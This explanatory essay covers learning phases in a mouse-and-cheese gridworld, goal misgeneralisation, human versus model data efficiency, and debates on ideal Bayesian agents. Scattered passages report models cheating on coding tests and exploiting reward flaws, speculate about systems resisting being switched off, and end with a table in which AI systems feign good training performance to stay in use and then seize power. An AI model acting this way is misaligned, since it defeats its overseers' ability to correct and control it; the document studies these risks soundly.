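The enclosure is a grid of 11 by 11 cells. The mouse earns a point for reaching the cheese, discounted for each step it takes, so the optimal policy is to take a shortest path there. The cheese appears in a random cell in a share α of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. In the main runs α was 0.6, so the cheese was in the corner in about 40% of episodes. (This doesn't match the caption of the main graph, where the figure is about a third.) Elliott and colleagues trained a network of roughly 200,000 weights with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely if reward follows them. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

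Training typically went through three phases. The table gives the average estimate of λ over 25 runs, with its standard deviation.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, whatever it observes | 28 ± 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if that is on a shortest path | 126 ± 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

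In phase 1, the mouse wastes moves by pushing against the walls. In phase 2, it navigates efficiently, but it finds randomly placed cheese only when the cheese is in the mouse's own row or column, or further up and to the left, toward the corner. This happens in 29% of random placements, so the mouse succeeds in 57.5% of all episodes. In the other episodes, it goes to the corner and gets no reward.

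Regret stayed nearly constant within each phase. At each transition, it fell sharply while the estimate of λ rose sharply. Late in phase 3, the estimate slowly declined although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this decline to gradient descent finding simpler ways of representing the same policy.

They also estimated λ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases 2 and 3 are equally good. The estimates often still had a spike or a change of slope at the transition between these phases. This suggests that something changed inside the network beyond its performance on those episodes, though these estimates varied much more from run to run.

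A learner can skip the middle phase. Elliott and colleagues tried twelve combinations of α and the discount factor γ, with 14 or 15 runs of each. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. With γ at 0.98 and α at 0.7, it did so in some runs. According to the theory, this happens when the best policy overtakes the simplest one before the intermediate policy can. A higher γ also prolonged phase 1, since wasted moves then reduce the return less. With α at 0.5, their fitted formula gives about 670 gradient steps before the move to phase 2 for γ = 0.97 and about 1,670 for γ = 0.99.

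### The proof and the experiment

The theorem describes the generalised posterior in the limit of infinite data. It assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point, which is true in a deterministic environment such as the mouse's. For suboptimal policies, like those of phases 1 and 2, it needs a further condition that researchers must check case by case. It also requires the policy to be a real analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. The experiment used a network with a kink in its response function, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

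Most importantly, the theorem is about Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the underlying theory as exact only for Bayesian learning. Elliott and colleagues call the connection to gradient descent an open problem and use the theory to make predictions. The runs confirmed the qualitative predictions, which were that regret would fall in sudden drops and that λ would rise at the same moments.

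The formula predicts the switch too early. In phase 2 the mouse loses about 0.37 points per episode compared with phase 3, and the estimated coefficients λ differ by about 203. With the experiment's own rewards as the unit, the formula puts the switch at about 4,600 episodes. Each gradient step used 9,600 episodes, so the posterior would have switched during the first step. In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the network was still heading for the corner after 2,000 steps, or 19 million episodes. The estimates of λ are rough, but even the largest coefficient possible for a network of this size would put the switch at about 4 million episodes. Most of the delay therefore probably comes from how slowly gradient descent changes the weights, rather than from a shortage of data.

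A comparison with the Bayes-optimal agent supports the same conclusion. Suppose such an agent knows how to move and assigns equal probability to the reward being for the cheese and for the corner. It needs only one episode with the cheese elsewhere to learn which is right, and until then it would visit both places if it had time. The network in phase 2 doesn't try both. It keeps going to the corner, even after millions of episodes have shown that the corner itself earns nothing.

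### The best policy for the data and the designer's goal

Elliott and colleagues contrast their theory with what they see as the standard view, in which later policies refine earlier ones and a learner fails to reach the optimum because of flawed optimisation or too little computing power. In their account, a worse policy can be "Bayes optimal" for the amount of data seen so far. A better search for the most probable policy would then find the same one, and only more data would displace it. If a designer stopped training at step 2,000, the mouse would seek the corner, even though the reward had always been for cheese.

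"Bayes optimal" here means the policy with the highest posterior probability, which depends partly on how many parameter settings produce that policy. In the rest of this subject, the Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward, regardless of how many networks would implement its policy. A policy can therefore be optimal in the first sense and still miss reward that an ideal agent could have collected with the same data.

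The wrong goal lasts longer when training rarely exposes it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) varied how often this happened in a maze version of the task and in two related games. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse kept seeking the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough to stop the mouse from seeking the dish.

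The free-energy formula gives a reason for such thresholds. If levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are ten times rarer, the wrong goal adds a tenth as much to the average loss, and the learner takes somewhat more than ten times as long to switch to the right one. Similarly, a small average error can hide a large error in a rare environment. In principle, longer training should still correct the goal, but substantially longer training in the dish game helped only slightly.

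Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results with methods that keep returning to the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. All of these methods worked in the corner game when only 1% of the original levels were telling. The most advanced one, which was given the true best reward for every level, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of telling levels tested, down to 0.001%. When it had to estimate the best reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

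If no training level separates the two goals, more data of the same kind can't help, because both policies have the same regret and the simpler one keeps its advantage however large n becomes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere while remaining fully capable. The mouse trained only with cheese in the corner is an example.

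### Early strategies that fade and early strategies that stay

Image classifiers show a similar sequence. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to tell low digits from high ones in pictures where the digit's colour was an easy but misleading clue (*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*). The networks relied on colour early in training and on shape later. Adding random noise to the pictures made them rely more on colour, and training on smaller batches made them rely on it less. Whether a shortcut fades therefore depends on the training method as well as the amount of data.

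A learner's early reliance on a misleading feature may never fade. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network learning the parity of two bits when another feature is correlated with the answer. The misleading feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. If the correlation is as strong as possible, the network always ends up relying on the misleading feature.

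An agent can keep a goal even after training on a different one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. They then let the agents choose between pairs of objects, most of them in combinations the agents had never seen. The researchers used some of the pairs to calculate a single score for each object, and these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

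Agents continued to value features of the first object after the second round of training. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents learned to value the new shape much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change their final preferences considerably. The generalised posterior does not depend on the order of training, because it adds up the evidence from all episodes. It is less surprising that old goals persisted, since the second round usually contained only the new object and so never penalised agents for valuing the old one.

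More training does not always bring a learner closer to what its designer wants. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes networks that first learn a general method for fitting lines to examples in their input, then replace it with a more complex one specialised to the tasks in their training data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) predicts similar switches from a trade-off between loss and complexity. In these cases, a designer who wanted the network to handle new tasks should have stopped training earlier. Unwanted behaviour can also return after it disappears. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that small language models tried to cheat on coding problems early in training, stopped, and later tried again and succeeded.

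*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the rise and fall of a general strategy in much simpler models, which only reweight a fixed set of features. Observing these stages is therefore not enough to confirm the free-energy explanation.

Learning does not always go from simple to complex. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later finds a rule that also covers new ones. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) finds that the later solution is simpler, as measured by a rough substitute for λ. If both solutions fit the training data, the simple rule has lower free energy under the formula from the start, so the long period of memorisation must come from how gradient descent searches.

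### Whether the stages appear in large models

Large language models are far more complex than a mouse with 121 cells and one kind of reward, but they also learn in stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that a language model's predictions at first follow the overall frequency of words, and then increasingly the frequency of five-word sequences, before the changes level off. The order was the same in all the models, although the timing differed. So an early language model, like the mouse, applies a simple rule consistently rather than making a less precise version of its later predictions. This evidence is limited to predictions and doesn't show whether goals develop in the same way.

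It is harder to say whether λ explains such stages. Researchers have estimated λ for models with up to 9 billion weights, but Ji and colleagues point out a problem with the usual method, which averages the loss over randomly altered weights. At this scale, the standard settings change each weight by several times its own size, so the altered model no longer makes the same predictions. If the changes are kept small enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects only the prior.

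Ji and colleagues made smaller, controlled alterations to Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, and tracked its ability to match brackets at 154 points in training. They compared how sensitive the predictions were to each component's weights with how much the predictions changed when they removed that component's output. Changes in the two measures were moderately correlated (0.51), but largely because both followed a trend across the whole model. Sensitivity to the weights is related to λ but is not the same quantity.

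Nobody has yet used λ to forecast a transition. Researchers have matched changes in λ to known events only after training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks. Forecasts for large models would also need to depend on more than the model's starting point. *SimHack* (2026), which studies when models begin to exploit flaws in their reward during reinforcement learning, finds that the timing depends on the whole training recipe and can't be predicted from the initial policy alone.

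## How much data current AI systems need compared with people

By adulthood, a person has heard and read a few hundred million words, while the largest language models train on tens of trillions. The ratio between these amounts doesn't account for how well each learner eventually performs or how much prior knowledge it started with, though writers on AI often quote it as a measure of how inefficiently machines learn.

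### Counting words

*The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words over 18 years, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. (Tokens are the units in which a language model reads text, mostly short words and parts of longer ones.) He writes that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a millionfold difference. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion, and it reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

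The figures for open models are firmer. The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency lists 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 (75,000 times Patel's figure for a person) and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout (200,000 times). Older ratios are lower because training sets were smaller. Frank (2023) estimated a ratio of 1,000 to 100,000. According to BabyLM (2026), a competition for models trained on little text, the 2022 model Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

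The human count is uncertain too. Recordings of toddlers suggest they hear a few million adult words a year, which would add up to tens of millions by age 12. Patel points out that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence.

A larger problem with the comparison is that models and people don't learn the same things. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, while a person who has heard or read 200 million words usually knows one or two languages and a few subjects well. Nobody knows what share of the trillions of tokens a model would need if it had to learn only what one person knows.

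### Counting hours of practice

Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He argues that this is at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed, even after adding the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience. The LessWrong essay gives about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla's customers using its supervised driving system, which allows a rough check. The table assumes an average speed of 30 miles per hour and 16 waking hours a day.

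| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the road | 6.7 million | 333 million |
| Multiple of 20 hours of practice | 330,000 | 17 million |
| Multiple of 16 years awake | 70 | 3,600 |

Patel's estimate fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's, unless Waymo's billions of simulated miles are included. Mileage is also a poor measure of the data a car needs, because many of these miles come from systems that could already drive, and the totals do not show how few miles would have been enough.

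The difference is also large in games. The essay estimates that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that reached the top league of *StarCraft II*, learned from 18 years' worth of recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. A person can become competitive in well under a year. Unlike the car makers' totals, these figures count experience the program actually trained on, although its designers weren't trying to keep them low.

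### What a child sees

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which a model trained only on text cannot do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a child receives in its first four years by multiplying two million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second and by the 16,000 hours the child is awake. The result is about 1,150 terabytes, 57 times the 20 terabytes he estimated for a language model's training text.

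The LessWrong essay revises this estimate. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits per second for each fibre rather than 10 bytes, and the second eye adds little because it sees almost the same scene. The essay's total over twelve years is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 300 terabytes. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens is about 80 terabytes, so the child receives four times as much. If one counts only the unpredictable part of the text, about 4 bits per token, the child receives 15 times as much.

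Patel's estimate for all the senses up to adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 16 bits per token, the essay's figure corresponds to 150 trillion tokens, which is hundreds or thousands of times more. The estimates differ so much because they depend on how much repetition one removes. A child who looks at the same living room all afternoon receives billions of bits but learns little after the first few minutes. The essay's figure accounts for compression in the retina, but not for repetition over hours and days.

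One way around this problem is to look at people who lack a sense. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. Yet he says that people who are born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where sight matters directly, and so are people who are both deaf and blind. Patel makes a similar argument. Neither cites a study, but if they are right, a child can lose almost all of its sensory data without losing general ability, so the amount of that data can't explain why people need so little text.

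The senses could still matter, since touch and movement also teach a child that objects persist and that things fall, perhaps with far fewer bits than sight requires. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the images that current models train on.

### What the scaling formula implies

The human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. If a synapse does about as much work as a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger, and larger models need less data to reach the same performance. Size might therefore explain the human advantage. Patel answers with a calculation based on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, when they developed Chinchilla:

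L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's average log loss per token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra losses from a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to several hundred training runs and got about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

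The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore have 1% more parameters in exchange for 1% less data. This lowers the parameter term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow by this factor before the loss returns to its old level. Since the data term is proportional to 1/Dᵝ, the developer can divide the amount of data by

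(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fit was inaccurate and published corrected values of about 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, which lower the result to about 7.1. We can calculate the savings for finite increases in size in the same way.

| Parameters, compared with the compute-optimal model | Data saved, original fit | Data saved, corrected fit |
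|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 20 times as many (Patel's figure for the brain) | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 100 times as many | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Infinitely many | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

A brain-sized model would therefore need about a quarter of the data, while people need only a tiny fraction of one percent. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

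The calculation is correct, but it has several limits. Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. The saving would stay finite, but its size is sensitive to the exponents. Halving both would square the saving, from about 8.5 to about 73.

It also applies only to a model whose balance of size and data minimizes training compute. Developers often train small models on far more data than that, because small models take less compute to run. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Most of its avoidable loss comes from its limited size, so by the same formula, a model with infinitely many parameters could reach the same loss with about 55 times less data using the original constants, or 170 times less using the corrected ones. It would still need at least 90 billion tokens, about 450 times a person's total.

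The LessWrong essay applies this point to cars. The computer in a recent Tesla can hold roughly 32 billion parameters, and the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. A small network needs more data to make up for its size, which may well explain much of the difference in how much data cars and people need to learn to drive, although nobody has shown that constants fitted to text apply to driving.

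The formula also treats every token as new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that laws of this type do not distinguish new text from repeated passes over the same text. These laws describe one way of training, so they can't rule out methods that learn more from each token.

Finally, the Chinchilla formula measures how well a model predicts the next token. According to the LessWrong essay, even the language models of 2022 were better at this than people. If human learning has its own scaling curve, it must be for other abilities, such as holding a conversation or learning a trade, which the formula doesn't measure.

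### Models trained on a child's share of words

A more direct comparison is to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and test what it has learned. The BabyLM competition has organised such experiments since 2023. Its main track allows 100 million words, including transcripts of speech to children, film subtitles and children's stories, and a smaller track allows 10 million. After the first round, Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded that models can learn robust rules of language from this much text, though not yet in ways plausible for a human mind. One implausible feature was how many times some models were trained on the same text, and the organisers have since limited competitors to ten passes.

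Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, compared the challenge's entries with people and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a grammar test called BLiMP, a model has to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as the Llama model, which had seen at least 10,000 times as much text. On GLUE, which tests understanding with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, all the entries did worse than both the Llama model and people. One study from the challenge's workshop also found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

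The top models in the 2026 round again scored much higher on BLiMP than on EWoK, which tests basic knowledge about the world. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score for a model trained on about 100 million words was 80.75% in early May. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading EWoK score in the same track was 59.54% in September. Guessing would give 50% on either test.

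Models trained on so little text also fail to learn quickly from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test their entrants on this but found in-context learning too unreliable. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times Patel's total for a person. A language model trained on as much language as a teenager has encountered is therefore close to the teenager in grammar, far behind in knowledge of the world, and almost unable to pick up a new task from a few examples.

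Adding images has not yet closed the gap. The 2025 round had a track in which half the words came with images, but its only entry scored below the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence that images don't help, because the organisers supplied them in a processed form that may have held the models back. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new competition on learning language together with other senses.

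*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixes the amount of text at 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person, and removes the limit on computation. Its methods include ensembling, or training several models separately and averaging their predictions. In a test that further trained an existing model, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than standard training on 73 billion, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

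The public competition Slowrun limits training data to 100 million tokens but sets no limit on computation. According to *q0* (2026), a strong entry now predicts new text as well as a standard model trained on ten times as many tokens, and the paper's own methods improve on that. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that ensembling and heavy regularization, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, continue to help well after ordinary training has begun to overfit.

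Both savings are larger than the limit of 7 to 8.5 that the Chinchilla formula sets for adding parameters. Known methods can therefore do better than Patel's calculation suggests. But the experiments used small amounts of text, and the savings may be smaller for models that train on trillions of tokens.

### Games without instructions

All these figures concern learning that changes a network's weights. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to compare how fast people and trained models adapt to something new. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and receives no instructions, so it must find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects such as keys, but they still rely on the basic ideas about objects and space that players used in Dubey and colleagues' platform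 game.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score on a level is the square of the ratio of the baseline to the model's number of actions, up to a cap. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Levels the model doesn't complete count as zero.

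Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum within eight months. The table combines the scores in *ARC-AGI-3* with those in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's analysis of the September result, reports that at its highest reasoning setting the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

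The result depended on memory. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes. It reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

The score counts only actions, so a model can reason at length before each move without penalty, which again saves data by using more computation. The run at the highest setting cost about $17,300, or over $300 per game, while people received about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses for finishing games. This gave people no financial reason to use fewer actions, and some might have done so if they had tried to.

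The low scores in March probably also had causes other than slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, completed every level. The human advantage in the number of steps also disappeared. The official test uses different and harder games, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that reading the grid was part of the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* argues against this explanation because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on one game when researchers gave it a hand-made strategy without changing how it received the picture. The same kind of help made no difference on another game.

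An agent described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, typically using 77% as many actions as humans. The 77% figure excludes the 40 levels the agent did not complete, where its learning failed.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the models had practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on an earlier version of the test, Gemini 3 used the test's own code for colours in its reasoning without having been told it, so it had probably seen many such puzzles in training. The games are also small, with fixed rules and clear goals. Still, the results show that by late 2026, a model trained on trillions of tokens could learn some unfamiliar environments from fewer observations than an ordinary adult.

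### Whether sample efficiency is improving

Most measurements of progress in language models concern computation rather than data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes collects three estimates, which imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. The amount of data needed doesn't necessarily fall at the same rate, because a more efficient way of running the same network on the same text would reduce the computation but not the number of tokens.

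Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks developers have mainly collected more and better data. Slowrun is one of the few direct measurements of training efficiency, and it covers only small amounts of text. The clearest trend is therefore in how fast trained models adapt to new tasks, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but that trend may also result from the additional training data.

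### Three readings of the difference

Patel largely accepts the ratios as they stand. He thinks people learn on a different curve and that making current models larger will not move them onto it. The scaling calculation is good evidence for this as long as the training method stays the same. But "a different curve" only describes the difference without explaining it. The cause might be a better algorithm, inborn knowledge, or any of the many other things a brain does differently.

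Byrnes believes that the brain uses a better, undiscovered algorithm. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, although he bases this mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs. He considers it coherent, but wrong, to think of the brain as an enormous language model whose size makes it sample-efficient. Brains learn continually and plan with a model of the world, and he says they do not learn by imitation in the way language models do. The circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a Transformer. These differences are real, but none of them by itself shows how much data it saves.

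His best evidence is the argument described earlier, that no existing general method could learn to drive the way a teenager does. This shows that something is missing, but not whether it is a new principle or a combination of known ones that nobody has yet built at sufficient scale.

The LessWrong essay takes the second view, arguing that most of the difference comes from unfair comparisons that ignore a person's earlier experience or match a brain against the small network in a self-driving car. Developers have also had little reason to save data while new text was cheap. To close the remaining gap, the essay points to existing methods such as learned world models, replay, synthetic data and larger networks. Most of these save data by using more computation, so it predicts that human-like efficiency will require more computing power than today's models use.

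The ARC-AGI-3 results support the essay's claim that a network with enough prior training can learn quickly. The essay's argument from brain size is weaker. It estimates that the brain is about 15 times larger than one of the largest current models, but by the formula it cites, that difference would reduce the data needed by only a factor of about four.

If infinite parameters reduced the data models need by a factor of 8.5 and the best training methods reduced it by another 17.5, multiplying the two would give a total saving of about 150 times. This estimate is rough, and it is generous because an ensemble is itself a way of using more parameters. The ratio of model to human data, measured in words, would then fall from between 50,000 and 500,000 to between about 300 and 3,000. Inborn knowledge, the senses and the much wider range of subjects that models learn might explain the rest, but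 nobody has measured any of the three well enough to say.

### An experiment that could separate them

The three readings predict different results for a learner that receives the same data as one person. Researchers could test these predictions by training models from random weights on about 200 million words, together with recordings from cameras and microphones that children wear. The models could be any size, and they could reread the data, generate more from it and practise on imagined experience without limit. They would then take the same tests as 18-year-olds, including learning an unfamiliar skill in about 30 hours.

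| Result | Reading it would support |
|---|---|
| Known methods approach human level as computation grows | The LessWrong essay |
| Known methods stop improving far below human level, however much computation they use | Patel and Byrnes |
| A new algorithm reaches human level with little computation | Byrnes |

Patel and Byrnes could both be right, since a better algorithm could explain a different curve. Failing to find such an algorithm would not prove Byrnes wrong, because one might still exist.

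Two variations would test particular explanations. If models did equally well without the video, this would confirm that what Patel and Byrnes say about blind people also holds for machines. If brief initial training on the output of a short program helped a lot, evolution could have provided a similar advantage through the genome.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* comes closest to this experiment, with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. But it mainly measures how well a model predicts text. To compare its models with an 18-year-old, researchers would need tests of what people learn from their 200 million words.

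## Whether models of ideal agents describe real learners

Arguments about advanced AI often start with an ideal agent, work out what it would do, and conclude that a sufficiently trained system will do the same. The inference has three premises:

1. Training lowers a system's regret.
2. The ideal agent's policy has the lowest possible regret.
3. Training goes on until the system's regret is close to that minimum.

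The first premise is true of many methods on average, but an agent that never tries lever B loses the same amount on every pull, and the mouse's regret barely changed over the millions of episodes in which it ran to the corner. The second premise is true by definition if the ideal is the informed agent, but the Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest regret only on average over its own prior. The third is false when an agent can fall into a trap or lacks the memory for the best policy. In other cases, the time required may grow exponentially, as it does in noisy parity and in Li and Teng's worst case.

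Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires an inference from how much reward a system loses to how it behaves. The mouse trained only with cheese in the corner has no regret in training, yet it runs to the empty corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

### Kosoy's benchmark

Few real systems calculate with Bayes' rule, so a theory of Bayesian agents may seem irrelevant to them. Byrnes raised this objection in a commentary on Kosoy's research. His example was deep Q-learning (the method behind DQN), which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action and keeps no list of hypotheses to update.

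Kosoy replied that a reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't deserve to be called reasonable unless its Bayesian regret vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. This is a claim about performance, and she makes no strong claim about what happens inside the algorithm.

Bayesian regret is regret averaged over possible environments, each weighted by its prior probability. In Kosoy's usual setting, it vanishes if it approaches 0 as the discount factor approaches 1, with total reward scaled so that earning one point at every step is worth 1. Ordinary Q-learning has vanishing Bayesian regret in this sense. Kosoy believes that deep reinforcement learning does too, although nobody can yet specify the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. Theorists can then use the ideal agent as a benchmark, studying what it would achieve and proving separately how far a non-Bayesian algorithm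 falls short of it.

A small Bayesian regret limits the regret in a single environment only if that environment has enough prior weight. If the average regret is r, the regret in an environment of weight w is at most r/w. When r is 0.001, an environment of weight 1/10 has a regret of at most 0.01. For an environment of weight one in a million, the bound is 1,000, which is no restriction because regret on this scale cannot exceed 1. A system may therefore match the benchmark in common environments long before it does so in rare ones.

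Approaching the limit can also take a very long time. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent earns nothing until it types the right password, and a wrong attempt sends it back to the start. A short program can describe this environment, and the agent's regret vanishes in the limit, but at a thousand attempts per second, it needs about 18,000 years on average to find a 50-bit password.

Without the word "natural", the claim would exclude very little, because a dogmatic prior can make almost any computable policy Bayes-optimal. Similarly, any behaviour is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann have argued for such reasons that nobody can infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees and is working on a measure of agency that accounts for a policy's complexity.

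A suitable prior must also give little weight to traps like the two-button panel, where no algorithm can do well on average. Kosoy's claim therefore applies to algorithms in worlds that an agent can learn. She and the commenter had earlier disagreed about whether our world is one of them.

### Byrnes's doubts about the theorems

Byrnes doubts that realizability ever holds in the real world, where a complete hypothesis would have to describe the agent itself.

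Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed with Alex Appel. A hypothesis in this theory is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members, instead of a single distribution. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. Suppose an agent observes an endless sequence of bits and suspects that every odd-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding hypothesis contains every distribution in which the odd-numbered bits are 0, whatever the others are. If the agent accepts this hypothesis, it will bet heavily on the odd-numbered bits and decline any bet it could lose on the even-numbered ones. The world needs to match the hypothesis only in the respects that the hypothesis describes.

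Byrnes prefers an approach modelled on prediction markets and suspects that infra-Bayesianism may take too much computation. Kosoy replied that the market approach covers only forecasting, whereas hers covers agents that act. She added that efficient algorithms exist for some simple cases. Those cases don't settle whether the theory will work for systems as complex as those Byrnes has in mind.

He also doubts the theorems will apply to the most capable algorithms. An AI that invents new concepts, he argues, has to choose what to think about, and it probably has to learn how through rewards for useful thoughts. Such a system could develop its own aims and resist being switched off. If a class of algorithms has this problem, nobody can prove a good regret bound for it without first solving the problem. Kosoy agreed that capable systems need to direct their own thinking and said she was trying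 to formalise this. She also thinks the Bayesian picture already includes the danger, in the form of malign hypotheses in the prior.

Byrnes found it suspicious that a regret bound could guarantee that an AI accepts being switched off when the proof includes nothing about a switch. Kosoy compared this to cryptography, where a proof of security covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. This explains how a general proof could cover a specific danger. Cryptographers have such proofs for protocols in use, but no one has the corresponding theorem for deep reinforcement learning.

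Some of these guarantees do extend to imperfect learners. In one of Kosoy's designs, an AI shares a keyboard with a person. The AI predicts what the person might do in the next hour, draws several samples from that prediction, say five, and carries out the one it expects the person to be happiest with later. If the person's own risk of falling into a trap in that hour is at most 1%, the risk that any of the five samples leads to one is at most 5%, so the limit holds even if the AI chooses badly among them. If the AI's predictions put up to 0.2 percentage points too much probability on dangerous actions, the limit rises only to 6%. But the calculation requires a limit on the prediction error in the situation at hand, which a low average error does not provide.

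### Equal reward from different motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded actions. Several quite different motives can lead to those actions equally well. The essay's example is a coding agent rewarded for passing tests and for a high score from a second model that judges its work.

| What the system pursues | Why it can earn full reward in training | What it may do in deployment |
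|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | Reward is its goal | Keep doing whatever would earn reward |
| A long-term goal of its own, such as making paperclips | It must perform well to remain in use | Try to gain lasting power |
| A patchwork of narrow goals, such as passing tests | Together the goals cover every training situation | Anything from much the same as in training to seizing power, depending on the goals |

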